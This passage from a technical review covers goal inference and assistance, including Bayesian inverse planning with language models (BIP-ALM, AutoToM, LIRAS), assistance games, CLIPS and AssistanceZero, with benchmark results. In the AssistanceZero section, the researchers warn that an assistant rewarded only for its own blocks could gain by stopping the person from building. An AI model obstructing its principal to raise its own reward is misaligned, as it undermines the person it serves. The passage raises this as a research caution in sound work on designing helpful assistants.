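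The exact observer is no more accurate than a method that considers a handful of words. It is exact only for its own model of the actor and its own prior. That model doesn't include a preference for words that continue the latest tower, and this preference was often a good guide in these scenes. With a slower, better planner, the exact observer reached 0.19 but took 38 seconds per move, while the combined method reached 0.20 in about 2 seconds.

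Two guesses would be too few for an assistant. The average accuracy is the same as with 50, but single runs differ widely. The standard deviation of the probability given to the true word was 0.22 with two guesses and 0.05 with 50.

### Words that nobody thought of

In a garden-path scene, early moves suggested *atom* and *custom*. People still favoured these words at step 8, and so did the combined method with two guesses. The proposals alone followed whatever the actor had touched last, because they keep no earlier guesses. With many guesses, the combined method dropped the misleading words sooner than people did, because it looks for new words after every move. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues suggest that people may look for new words only some of the time.

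In another scene the word was *chump*, and the moves made *jump* and *hump* look likely. Most people didn't think of *chump* until step 12, the last one. The combined method with two guesses mostly missed it too. The exact observer, whose list of goals included *chump* from the start, gave it a significant probability by step 10.

An observer can't assign any probability to a word it hasn't thought of, and its probabilities for the other words don't show that one is missing. Suppose the moves have a probability of 0.02 under *jump*, 0.02 under *hump* and 0.5 under *chump*, and *chump* has a tenth of the prior of either of the others. An observer who considers all three words gives *chump* a probability of 0.56, while one who has thought of only *jump* and *hump* gives each of them 0.50. The only sign of the missing word is that the moves are improbable under both, and rescaling the probabilities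 to add up to one removes that information.

More draws reduce the risk. If each draw has a 1 percent chance of producing *chump*, the chance of producing it at least once over ten moves is 18 percent with two draws after each move and 99 percent with 50. More draws don't help if the proposals can never produce the word.

### Goals as programs

A word specifies one arrangement of blocks, but many household goals have to apply in rooms the observer hasn't seen. If a robot watches someone put a spatula and then a brush upright into a pot, it should be able to do the same with a whisk and a ladle. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) represents such a goal as a short Python program. The program takes a description of the scene and returns a task for a planner, including any required order and any conditions that must hold along the way. Here it finds the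 utensils, sorts them by size and specifies that each must go upright into the pot.

Nobody can list all possible programs, so the robot's vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, proposes some after seeing one to three demonstrations. A planner then scores each program by how rational the demonstration would have been if the program described its goal. The vision-language model receives the scores and notes on what failed, then proposes a revised set. After several rounds, the robot keeps the highest-scoring program. In a new scene, it runs the program and plans from scratch instead of copying the demonstrated movements.

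The score applies the Boltzmann rule twice, to the demonstrator's choice of strategy and to the movements that carry it out. To score the choice of strategy, the planner also works out strategies that the demonstrator didn't use. Someone who puts a mug down halfway to its coaster may have done so on purpose, but only if moving it straight to the coaster would have been easier. A strategy scores better if there are many good ways to carry it out, since people tend to avoid plans that work only with a perfect grip.

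Zandonati and colleagues first tested the method, which they call RIR, on 35 simulated tasks such as moving the largest triangle to the top right and the other triangles to the bottom left. They compared it with the same vision-language model working without the planner's scores. The table shows how often the robot did the right thing in new scenes:

| Tasks | Demonstrations | With planner scores | Without |
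|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30% | 19% |
| Spatial | 3 | 59% | 22% |
| Spatial, with conditions or counting | 3 | 24% | 14% |

Extra demonstrations hardly help a model that can't test its guesses against them. RIR was still much less accurate than people at naming the task, and matched them only when it was allowed five guesses and they were allowed one.

On a real robot arm, RIR found a correct program for three of four tasks, whether it had seen one demonstration or three. Without the planner's scores, the vision-language model found none. The inferred programs led to correct plans in 42 percent of new scenes after one demonstration and 57 percent after three. Removing the scores cut the 57 percent to 10 percent. RIR succeeded on the same three tasks each time, so its 75 percent success rate reflects results on four tasks more than on 12 separate trials. These figures exclude the robot's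 physical mistakes, mostly missed or dropped objects.

The programs are open-ended, but the planner they call can only pick up, move and place things. If someone wiped a table while moving the cups, RIR could explain the demonstration only in terms of the cups. RIR also discards the runners-up at the end, although an assistant could use them to decide what to ask.

### A prior for goals that nobody has listed

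An observer considering three possible goals can start by giving each a probability of one third. If the number of possible goals is unlimited, equal probabilities would all have to be zero, so the observer needs some reason to favour certain goals.

In Block Words, a prior based on how often words appear in ordinary text fitted people's guesses badly. The best fit came from a much flatter prior, which amounts to taking the fourth root of each frequency, so a word that is 10,000 times as common as another starts out only 10 times as probable. People seem to expect a wider range of words in a game than in conversation. The researchers think a prior based on people's own guesses would fit even better.

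The prior can also depend on effort, as in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, which gives a higher prior to goals that are easier to reach from the starting point. An observer can compute this prior for any goal it thinks of, without data on how often people pursue it. But when the list of goals is open, there is nearly always a similar goal that takes less effort. *Ink* takes fewer moves than *pink*, so this prior would favour it even though people may not prefer short words.

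For programs, Zandonati and colleagues include an optional prior that favours short ones. A goal that says more about how to do something explains a matching demonstration better, and without some penalty the observer would keep adding conditions. Suppose that only 1 in 20 easy ways of moving a mug to a coaster keep it upright throughout. Each upright demonstration then favours the program that requires this by a factor of 20. If the extra condition takes 10 more bits to write, and each bit halves the prior, that program starts out 1,024 times less probable:

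| Upright demonstrations | Probability that the mug must stay upright |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.89 |

Simplicity works here because Zandonati and colleagues fix the planner in advance. The observer compares only goals and doesn't consider that the demonstrator might be doing the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity can't separate goals from mistakes when the planner is also unknown.

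Their other source of prior knowledge is the vision-language model, which tends to propose things that people plausibly want. Block Words divides each weight by the probability of having proposed the word, so that its results reflect the stated prior rather than how often each word was proposed. RIR doesn't make this correction, and the researchers describe its result as a ranking of the programs in the pool, without the guarantees of a proper particle filter. They also can't update which goals the vision-language model tends to propose, because it is an external system, so a robot would start from the same guesses after a year in one kitchen as on its first day.

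## Household scenes: language models inside inverse planning

Zandonati and colleagues used a language model to propose goals and a planner to judge how well each one explained a demonstration. Other researchers have used a language model for both steps. One of their main tests is *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 600 questions about people searching a home for an object. It tests theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want.

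Each question comes with a video clip from a household simulator, a written description of the rooms and the person's actions, and two possible answers. Neither answer is certain, but one is much more likely than the other. Half of the questions state a goal and ask about a belief, and the other half ask about the goal. The 134 videos show an average of 36 actions each.

### Karen closes the oven

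In one scene, the oven contains a cupcake and a plate. Karen opens it and closes it again. If asked whether she has been trying to get a salmon or a plate, most people would say the salmon, because someone who wanted a plate would have taken it.

Jin and colleagues' program, BIP-ALM (Bayesian Inverse Planning Accelerated by Language Models), reaches the answer in four steps:

1. It turns the video and the text into a single list of facts, such as "the plate is in the oven", and a single list of actions.
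2. For each possible goal, it tracks where the person might think the object is. At first this could be anywhere, and the program removes places as the person looks in them.
3. A language model reads the situation, the goal and the belief, and gives the probability of the action that the person actually took.
4. The program multiplies the results.

If G and H are two hypotheses, each made up of a goal and a belief, and all goals are equally likely beforehand, the odds are

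P(G | a₁, …, aₙ) / P(H | a₁, …, aₙ) = π(a₁ | G) / π(a₁ | H) × … × π(aₙ | G) / π(aₙ | H) × B

Here π(a | G) is the language model's probability for action a, and B compares how plausible the two final beliefs are, given what the person has seen. This is Bayes' rule for goals, with the language model replacing both the Boltzmann rule and the planner behind it, so the program never has to search for a plan.

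For Karen, the action ratios multiply to 1.32 in favour of the salmon, which gives it a probability of 0.57. Opening the oven had favoured the plate, since there was one inside. If that step had a ratio of 0.6, closing the oven must have had a ratio of 2.2. A language model that assigns closing the oven about the same probability under either goal might give a ratio of only 1.1. The product would then be 0.66, and the program would answer "plate".

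### The scores in 2024

The language models inside BIP-ALM were small, with 6 and 7 billion parameters. Jin and colleagues first trained them to predict actions in 1,000 other simulated videos, where the person's goal and beliefs were known. They compared BIP-ALM with GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and with 180 people who answered a sample of 120 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, including only the better of the two BIP-ALM models. Guessing would score 50%.

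| What the question turns on | People | GPT-4V alone | BIP-ALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief: the object is in the container she is about to open | 96 | 94 | 88 |
| Belief: the object isn't in that container | 97 | 13 | 68 |
| Belief: she passed a container earlier and never went back | 100 | 59 | 85 |
| Goal: she is walking to a container that holds one of the objects | 90 | 56 | 63 |
| Goal: the same, but she thinks the object isn't there | 92 | 27 | 77 |
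| Goal: she opened a container and closed it, taking nothing | 83 | 4 | 72 |
| Goal: the object is farther along her path | 89 | 52 | 80 |
| All questions | 93.0 | 44.0 | 76.7 |

GPT-4V's scores of 13 and 4 are far below chance, so it was repeating the same mistake. On the false-belief questions, it seemed to confuse what the person thought with what was true. On questions like Karen's, Jin and colleagues suspect that it assumed the goal had to be something in the container she had just opened. Language models made a similar error in the closed Japanese restaurant example, where they inferred a person's favourite food from the meal he ended up with.

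Part of BIP-ALM's lead came from training. Without training, its two versions scored 65.3 and 59.7, still ahead of GPT-4V, so the Bayesian calculation helped even with a much weaker language model. Training didn't help a language model on its own in the same way. Jin and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter video model on the same recordings, and it scored 47.5.

BIP-ALM's lead over GPT-4 was smaller when GPT-4 was given two worked examples. On text alone, GPT-4 then scored 66.2 and the better BIP-ALM model scored 71.7, but GPT-4 still missed every question like Karen's.

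The simulated people were also easy to model, because a program produced their behaviour. Jin and colleagues therefore asked three people to control the character in two new apartments and wrote 120 more questions about what they did. BIP-ALM scored 77.0 on these and GPT-4V 48.9, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on simulated behaviour. But three players is a small sample, and the researchers had assigned the objects they searched for.

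### Choosing what to model

BIP-ALM assumes one person looking for one object. It scored 33.9 on *MuMA-ToM* (2024), a later test with several people who may help or hinder each other, while the language model GPT-4o scored 63.6 on its own. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report these figures in *AutoToM*. They wanted a program that could choose what to model automatically.

Their program, also called AutoToM, uses GPT-4o throughout. It first reads the story and lists the states, actions and remarks in order. It then builds the smallest model that might answer the question, using only the last moment of the story. GPT-4o proposes a few values for each hidden variable, such as a belief or a goal, and estimates the probabilities that link them. The program combines these by Bayes' rule and scores the model:

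U = −H − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when the program gives one answer a probability of 1 and 0.693 when it gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each. If U is below −0.693, the program tries adding a variable, and if that doesn't help enough, it goes back one more step in the story.

In one example, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey nibbles them without her knowledge, and she starts arranging them into a bouquet. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model includes only the state of the roses, what she saw and what she believes. GPT-4o's estimates don't settle whether she noticed the damage, so the probability that she believes the roses are fresh is 0.50 and U is −0.733. The program then adds her action and her goal of making a beautiful bouquet. Someone with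 that goal is unlikely to use roses she thinks are damaged, so the probability rises to 0.97 and U to −0.195.

The threshold is low. With two possible answers and three hidden variables, the program stops as soon as one answer reaches a probability of about 0.67. The score also rises with certainty even when the answer is wrong, so a poor but confident model will pass.

In the February 2025 version of the paper, AutoToM scored 75.5 on MMToM-QA, and GPT-4o alone scored 44.0. Across five tests, AutoToM averaged 80.9 and GPT-4o averaged 63.4. The table compares the full program with simplified versions on three of the tests. Hi-ToM asks about nested beliefs, such as what one person thinks another person thinks.

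| Version | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM | Calls to GPT-4o per MMToM-QA question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 75.5 | 81.4 | 72.5 | 31 |
| Always the same model (a POMDP) | 79.8 | 50.8 | 67.0 | 41 |
| Last moment only | 74.3 | 78.3 | 44.5 | 13 |
| Every moment | 76.5 | 79.3 | 69.0 | 117 |

Choosing the model automatically scores about four points lower than using a fixed model that suits the test, as a POMDP suits MMToM-QA, but a fixed model fails badly on tests it doesn't suit.

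In the row for the last moment, a program that ignores nearly the whole video loses about one point on MMToM-QA, so most of the questions must depend on the final action. The maze experiments had the same weakness, since a rule that used only the alien's last move did almost as well as the best model. A high score on MMToM-QA is therefore weak evidence that a system can follow someone through a long search.

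AutoToM is also much better at inferring beliefs than goals. On MMToM-QA, it answered 88.7 percent of the belief questions correctly and 62.3 percent of the goal questions. A simpler method that asks GPT-4o to take each character's perspective scored 71.0 on Hi-ToM, almost as high as AutoToM, but only 51.0 on MMToM-QA.

### A small model that steers a large one

Training improved BIP-ALM, and a larger language model knows more about how people behave, but training a very large model is expensive. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, keep Jin and colleagues' Bayesian calculation and change only where the action probabilities come from. They train a small model and use the change in its predictions to correct a large one:

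π(a) = (1 / Z) × π_large(a) × π_trained(a) / π_untrained(a)

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose someone who wants a plate has just opened the oven and found one, and the only options are to take it or close the door. The large model gives closing the door a probability of 0.40. The small model gave it 0.50 before training and 0.20 after. The adjusted figures are 0.40 × 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.16 for closing the door and 0.60 × 0.80 / 0.50 = 0.96 for taking the plate. After rescaling, the probability of closing is 0.14. Only the effect of training carries over, so any bias in the small model that training left unchanged cancels out.

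All the rows below use Llama 3.1, a family of openly available language models, inside the same Bayesian calculation. The sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model that supplies the action probabilities | All questions | Questions like Karen's |
|---|---|---|
| 8, untrained | 65.2 | 23 |
| 405, untrained | 69.4 | 21 |
| 8, trained | 75.7 | 63 |
| 70, trained directly | 71.9 | 29 |
| 70, steered by the trained 8 | 79.4 | 71 |
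| 405, steered by the trained 8 | 81.3 | 76 |

Making the model 50 times larger added four points, while training the small model added more than ten. Size alone did not improve results on questions like Karen's. The untrained models score well below chance on these questions, as we would expect if they assign closing the oven a high probability whatever the goal, so that the answer depends on the earlier opening. Bayes' rule can't correct this, because it takes the probabilities as given.

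The steered 405-billion-parameter model beat BIP-ALM by 4.6 points. It also scored between 79.7 and 80.5 on scenes moved to five unfamiliar settings, including a medieval castle and outer space, so the training also worked outside apartments.

### Writing the whole model from a description

In the third design, Ying and colleagues' Language-Informed Rational Agent Synthesis (LIRAS), the language model writes code and doesn't estimate any probabilities. This is the system that wrote the POMDP for the food trucks. The code has two parts: the rules of the world, such as what a key can open, and a description of the actor, such as what they can see and which goals they might have. The language model also translates each picture into this code, one grid square at a time. A planner and a Bayesian program based on Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* then compute the probabilities,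 assuming that the actor chooses by the Boltzmann rule.

This design makes it easy to change the rules. Ying and colleagues showed people the same mazes with different instructions about the keys and asked how likely each of four gems was to be the player's goal. In one maze, the player walks up and turns right towards a blue key. When each key could open only one door, people thought the player wanted gem B, because there were closer keys for the other gems. When keys could be reused, the blue key could also lead to gem A, and people rated A and B about equally likely. LIRAS shifted its answer in the same way. OpenAI's o3, working alone, rated the two gems about equally likely under the first rule and favoured B under the second.

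The table gives correlations with people's average ratings. The last column shows how well one half of the participants predicted the other half.

| Rule | LIRAS | o3 alone | Other half of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key opens one door of its colour | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Each door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Keys can be used again | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| A key opens a door of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
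| Two players, one helping the other | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

LIRAS's judgments match people's about as closely as people's match one another's. But o3 does about as well as LIRAS under every rule except one. In another task, where an astronaut crosses different kinds of terrain to collect packages, o3 was slightly better than LIRAS at inferring how hard each terrain was to cross (0.80 against 0.75) and far worse at inferring how much the astronaut wanted each package (0.33 against 0.87). The language model inside LIRAS was Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much lighter model than o3.

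The method's instructions have to list the possible actions and rules, even that people can't walk through buildings, and the pictures have to be grids. It could not handle camera footage of a kitchen. The system tries again if the code doesn't run, but code that runs can still describe the wrong world. Ying and colleagues also tried to test AutoToM on their scenes by having a language model describe the pictures, but they dropped the comparison because the descriptions contained too many errors.

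### What Bayes' rule still contributes

Explicit Bayesian inference can still improve the results when a language model supplies the probabilities or writes the model that produces them. In the key mazes, as with the food trucks, LIRAS did much worse when the language model had to do the inference itself, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.57.

The calculation scores every hypothesis by how likely the observed action would be if that hypothesis were true. GPT-4V could choose the plate because it was in the oven, but BIP-ALM has to estimate how someone who wanted the plate would behave once they saw it. Updating is also simple, since each new action adds one more ratio to multiply. People can inspect the result too. For example, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues measured how much the small model changed the large one's scores at each step, and found that the changes grew as the inference went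 on. When AutoToM gives no clear answer about Kavya, a reader can see that the model leaves out what she did.

However, consistent inference can still give wrong answers if the language model's probability estimates are wrong. Zhang, Jin and colleagues report that GPT-4o's estimates can be inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. Small errors also build up. If a language model overestimates the probability of each action under one goal by 10 percent relative to another, then after 36 actions the odds are wrong by a factor of about 31, and a program that should consider the two goals equally likely is 97 percent sure of one. This may partly explain why AutoToM did slightly worse on average when it used every moment of a story, although its developers attribute the drop to distracting information.

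MMToM-QA can't reveal this kind of error because it scores only which answer a program rates as more probable. In one question, Elizabeth is about to open a microwave that doesn't contain the water glass she wants, and the task is to infer whether she thinks it does. BIP-ALM's language model estimates that her action is 1.82 times as likely if she thinks the glass is there, which on its own gives that belief a probability of 0.65. In a similar question about Mark, AutoToM gives 0.998. Both answers get full marks. Under the illustrative values used for Horvitz's rule, an assistant relying on these probabilities would ask Elizabeth what she wanted but act for Mark without asking.

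The questions also supply the hypotheses. Suppose there are ten things, including the salmon, that Karen hasn't come across yet, and each was as likely a goal as the plate before she started. If closing the oven counts equally in favour of all ten, the probability of the salmon is only 0.09, so an assistant that has to fetch something can't rely on the 0.57 that earned BIP-ALM a correct answer. AutoToM has to propose values for the other hidden variables itself, and it discards those that GPT-4o rates as unlikely. This cuts computation by about a third with no loss of accuracy on the tests, but if GPT-4o wrongly rejected the possibility that Kavya hadn't seen the monkey, later evidence couldn't restore it.

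### Newer models on their own

Language models still scored well below people on MMToM-QA in 2025. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues report that, with text alone, DeepSeek-R1 scored 61.5 and OpenAI's o3-mini 55.6. Both models were trained to reason before answering. The researchers' own method scored 77.8 and people 82.5. On questions like Karen's, the two models scored 45 and 39, well above GPT-4's 3 but still no better than guessing.

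Both models date from early 2025, and far stronger ones have appeared since. Two evaluations from 2026 tested GPT-5 in different ways. In an experiment published in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models predicted where a character would look for an object that someone had moved. GPT-5 put almost all its probability on the place where the character had last seen the object, at every level of reasoning effort. GPT-4o put only 43 percent there in one version of the story. GPT-4V had failed on this kind of false belief in 2024.

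*OmniToM* (2026), which requires models to spell out who believes what in a story, is harder. GPT-5 scored from about 73 to 95 out of 100 on it, depending on the kind of story and the aspect of belief. Neither test involves watching someone search a home or inferring a goal from a series of actions, the tasks on which models on their own did worst.

The hybrid systems' lead on MMToM-QA is therefore well established only for models up to early 2025. Results with o3 suggest that the lead was already shrinking in simple mazes, and a newer model might match the hybrids on two-choice questions without explicit Bayesian calculation. Even then, the model's probabilities might not be good enough to act on.

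## Two assistants: CLIPS and AssistanceZero

An assistant has to act on its estimate of the goal, often before the goal is clear, and the principal then reacts to what it does, whereas the household systems only have to answer a question. CLIPS and AssistanceZero are programs that infer a principal's goal and help to reach it. Both build on a formal model called an assistance game.

### A game with a shared reward

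Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a person and a robot. Both see the state of the world and each other's actions, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state, a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the robot, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with only a prior over it. The best pair of strategies has the highest expected total reward.

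In an assistance game, the robot tries to get the person what they want while learning what that is. A robot that instead adopted the reward function of someone it watched making coffee every morning would want coffee for itself. To choose well, the assisting robot needs only the current state and its probabilities for θ, so the problem becomes a POMDP in which it can't see the person's goal.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a paperclip is worth θ to a person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The person makes two items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

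If the robot had to go first, it should make 50 of each, which is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 of one kind would be worth 45 on average. If it waits and the person makes two staples, it can infer that θ is below one half, and 90 staples are then worth 67.5 on average. Seeing one action is therefore worth 17.5, and the robot should wait unless the delay would lose more than that. A question that revealed the same thing would be worth the same. A robot that already knew θ would have no reason to wait or ask. Horvitz's rule for when to ask depends on the value of the question, which in an assistance game follows from how much the answer would improve the robot's choice.

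The game also changes what the person should do. If θ is 0.49, someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But the robot would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. In the best solution, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. The person has a reason to teach, even though the rules don't require it, because the robot's mistakes lower the reward for both.

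Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated people showing a robot around a grid. The robot did better afterwards when the simulated person chose a path to inform it than when the person took the most rewarding path. It did best when it assumed the person's choices were moderately random. If it assumed they were completely random, it learned nothing from them. If it assumed they were perfect, many different rewards predicted the same path, so the person could not signal which one was right.

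The best solution requires the person and the robot to have agreed on their strategies beforehand, which is unrealistic. It is also hard to compute, although *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is rational. CLIPS and AssistanceZero simplify the problem by fixing a model of the person and looking for good ways to help someone who behaves like that model.

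### How CLIPS interprets a request

Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) presented CLIPS in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*. They tested it on a two-player version of Doors, Keys & Gems, in which the principal wants one of four gems and the assistant can fetch keys and open doors. They also used a household simulator in which the principal sets a table or collects food and drink.

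CLIPS treats the principal as someone who plans for both players and expects the assistant to do its share:

1. For each possible goal, a planner works out a joint plan, using the Boltzmann rule to choose the actions of both players.
2. The principal follows her part of the plan. If she speaks, she mentions a few important actions from it, such as handing over a key.
3. A language model estimates how likely she would be to express those actions in the words she used.
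4. The program multiplies the goal prior by the probability of the principal's moves and the probability of her words:

P(g | moves, words) ∝ P(g) × P(moves | plan for g) × P(words | plan for g)

The last term sums over every short list of actions she might have had in mind, weighting each by how well it fits the sentence. The language model scores only the wording, and the planner determines which actions make sense for each goal. The program infers β along with the goal, considering 33 values between 1/8 and 32.

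In one of the scenes, the principal asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys. Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. One red key would help her reach the yellow gem, another would help her reach the blue gem, and the green gem needs no red key. She takes one step towards the yellow and green gems and away from the blue one, then says, "Can you pass me the red key?" A step in the wrong direction adds 2 to the cost, and β = 1. She would say this with probability 0.20 if her plan includes getting a red key from the assistant, and 0.01 if it doesn't.

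| Goal | Probability of the step | Probability of the words | Posterior from the step alone | From the words alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Blue | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| Green | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The words fit yellow and blue equally well, and the step fits yellow and green equally well. Only yellow fits both, so the assistant should fetch the key for the yellow gem.

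CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals, which isn't always the best action for the most likely goal. In another scene, the principal asks it to unlock a red door, and there are two. Door 2 is the more efficient way to the blue gem, which CLIPS considers more likely than the green one, but only Door 3 leads to both gems. Suppose blue has a probability of 0.66, Door 3 takes 2 extra steps if she wants blue, and opening Door 2 adds 20 if she wants green. The expected number of extra steps is 0.66 × 2 = 1.3 for Door 3 and 0.34 × 20 = 6.8 for Door 2. CLIPS opened Door 3. When the researchers had the assistant help with one goal picked at random in proportion to its probability, it opened Door 2 in 66 percent of cases.

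### How well CLIPS did

The researchers wrote 30 problems for the gem game, each showing the assistant some of the principal's moves and a single instruction. They also showed the problems to 100 people, who judged which gems the principal might want and which keys or doors the assistant should deal with. *Precision* is the share of a method's chosen keys and doors that were right, and *recall* is the share of the right ones that it chose.

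| Method | Probability given to the true gem | Precision of help | Recall of help | Length of plan, relative to CLIPS | Correlation with people's views of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.74 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.15 |
| Literal reading of the instruction | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | – |
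| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.10 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |

In the literal row, the assistant carried out the instruction as efficiently as possible without considering the principal's goal. GPT-4V scored barely above the 0.25 expected from guessing among four gems. It often misread the picture and mentioned keys and doors that weren't there, so its score is weak evidence about how well it reasons about goals.

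The household results were similar. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from moves alone. In one example, the principal puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives". The assistant has to infer from the plates that she needs three of each.

The principal in these experiments was a program, not a real person. It followed a joint plan, much as CLIPS assumes, but worked alone if the assistant seemed ten times as likely to be acting at random as to be cooperating. In the one gem problem where CLIPS inferred the goal badly, the principal's moves were inefficient for its true goal, and CLIPS confidently did the wrong things.

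The comparison also held each method's probabilities fixed once the principal had spoken. When the researchers let the assistant keep watching while it helped, the plans of the version that used only moves went from 68 percent longer than those of the original CLIPS to 15 percent longer in the gem game. In the household problems they were only 3 percent longer, while CLIPS's own plans became 12 percent longer because the assistant and the principal got stuck reacting to each other in one problem. An instruction is thus most useful early on, since an assistant can later learn much of the same information by watching.

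CLIPS can't ask what the principal wants. It chooses actions as if its uncertainty will be gone after the next step, so asking a question never appears worthwhile. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest planning ahead over what the assistant might learn, as the full assistance game requires. CLIPS also checks every goal on its list, which was feasible because each setting had only four gems or six to twelve household goals.

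### A house in Minecraft

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A principal builds a house in a Minecraft world of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. Only the principal can see the finished design, which appears as a transparent blueprint. Both the principal and the assistant can place and break blocks, and they gain a point for each correct change and lose one for each wrong change.

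If the assistant thinks a block is right with probability p, placing it has an immediate value of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. Some jobs, such as digging out the foundation, require little knowledge of the design, while adding decorations requires a lot. The assistant can't check every possible house, but the designs came from houses people had built, which have enough in common for it to make good guesses.

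Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a program learns by trial and error. The best version built only 7 percent of the house. The researchers think this is because most of the blocks an untrained assistant places are wrong, so it learns to do almost nothing. They had rewarded that version only for its own blocks to make the signal clearer, but they warn that such an assistant could gain by stopping the principal from building and placing the blocks itself. With a shared reward, it gains nothing by taking over work the principal would have done equally well.

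AssistanceZero learns to predict separately from learning to act. Its neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and estimates four things:

- which actions the assistant should consider
- how much reward the pair can still expect
- which type of block belongs in each position
- what the principal will do next

AssistanceZero then uses these estimates in a search method adapted from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. The search simulates an action by the assistant, draws the principal's response from the predicted actions, and works out the new state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted designs. After many simulated sequences, it favours the actions it has tried most often, which are generally those that led to good results.

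The search also treats the principal's imagined actions as evidence about the design. For example, if the assistant gives a position a 0.6 chance of being stone, its expected reward for placing stone there is 0.2. If it instead imagines the principal placing stone there, it first updates its prediction of the design. Because the principal knows the design, the chance of stone might rise to 0.95 and the expected reward to 0.9.

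CLIPS runs a planner for each goal, whereas AssistanceZero trains a network to predict the design from the actions so far. The network learns from many games with a simulated principal, which works because the researchers know the true design in every training game.

### Comparison with assistants that imitate

Laidlaw and colleagues compared AssistanceZero with two other assistants. They trained one to predict a principal's next actions and to take them when it was confident, much as a program that completes code does. They then trained a copy of it further to imitate an experienced player who had helped people build. The table shows results with a simulated principal on houses that the assistants hadn't seen in training:

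| Assistant | House completed | Principal's place and break actions | Share of house built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the principal's actions | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the principal about 27 percent of the work, but the comparison favours it in two ways. It had trained with the same simulated principal used in the test, and the imitating assistant learned from recordings of a human assistant in only nine games. The researchers tried 540 combinations of settings for the imitating assistant, but more recordings might have helped it more. They didn't test reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind many chatbots, because it is hard to apply when two players act over a long game.

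Sixteen people then each built a house five times. After a practice round, they built alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant, in varying order and without knowing which assistant they had. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant's at 1.7 and the human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

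This is better evidence than a simulation, since the assistant had never played with these people. But each person built the same house every time from a blueprint, so they had little reason to hesitate or change their minds about the design.

### When the model of the principal is wrong

CLIPS assumes that the principal plans efficiently for both players and speaks in order to summarise the plan. AssistanceZero assumes that the principal acts like the simulated one it trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues built several simulated principals and compared them with recordings of five people:

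| Simulated principal | Error in predicting people's actions when they build alone | Share of house it builds alone in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly Boltzmann-rational (PPO) | 12.2 | 99% |
| Close to optimal (AlphaZero) | 6.9 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitates people, with search | 2.0 | 75% |
| The people themselves | – | 80% |

The rational models build much faster than people and predict human actions badly. The program that only imitates people predicts their actions well, but its small errors accumulate and it builds more slowly than they do. Adding search to the imitation program keeps its behaviour and speed close to a person's, and the final assistant was trained with this combined model.

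They also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. The assistants trained with the two rational models did worst, which the researchers take as evidence against modelling people as rational or Boltzmann-rational. But the test partners were simulated, and only one model was roughly Boltzmann-rational, so a different level of randomness might have worked better. The finding also doesn't conflict with CLIPS's good results, because the principals that CLIPS helped were themselves planners.

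### How helping changes the evidence

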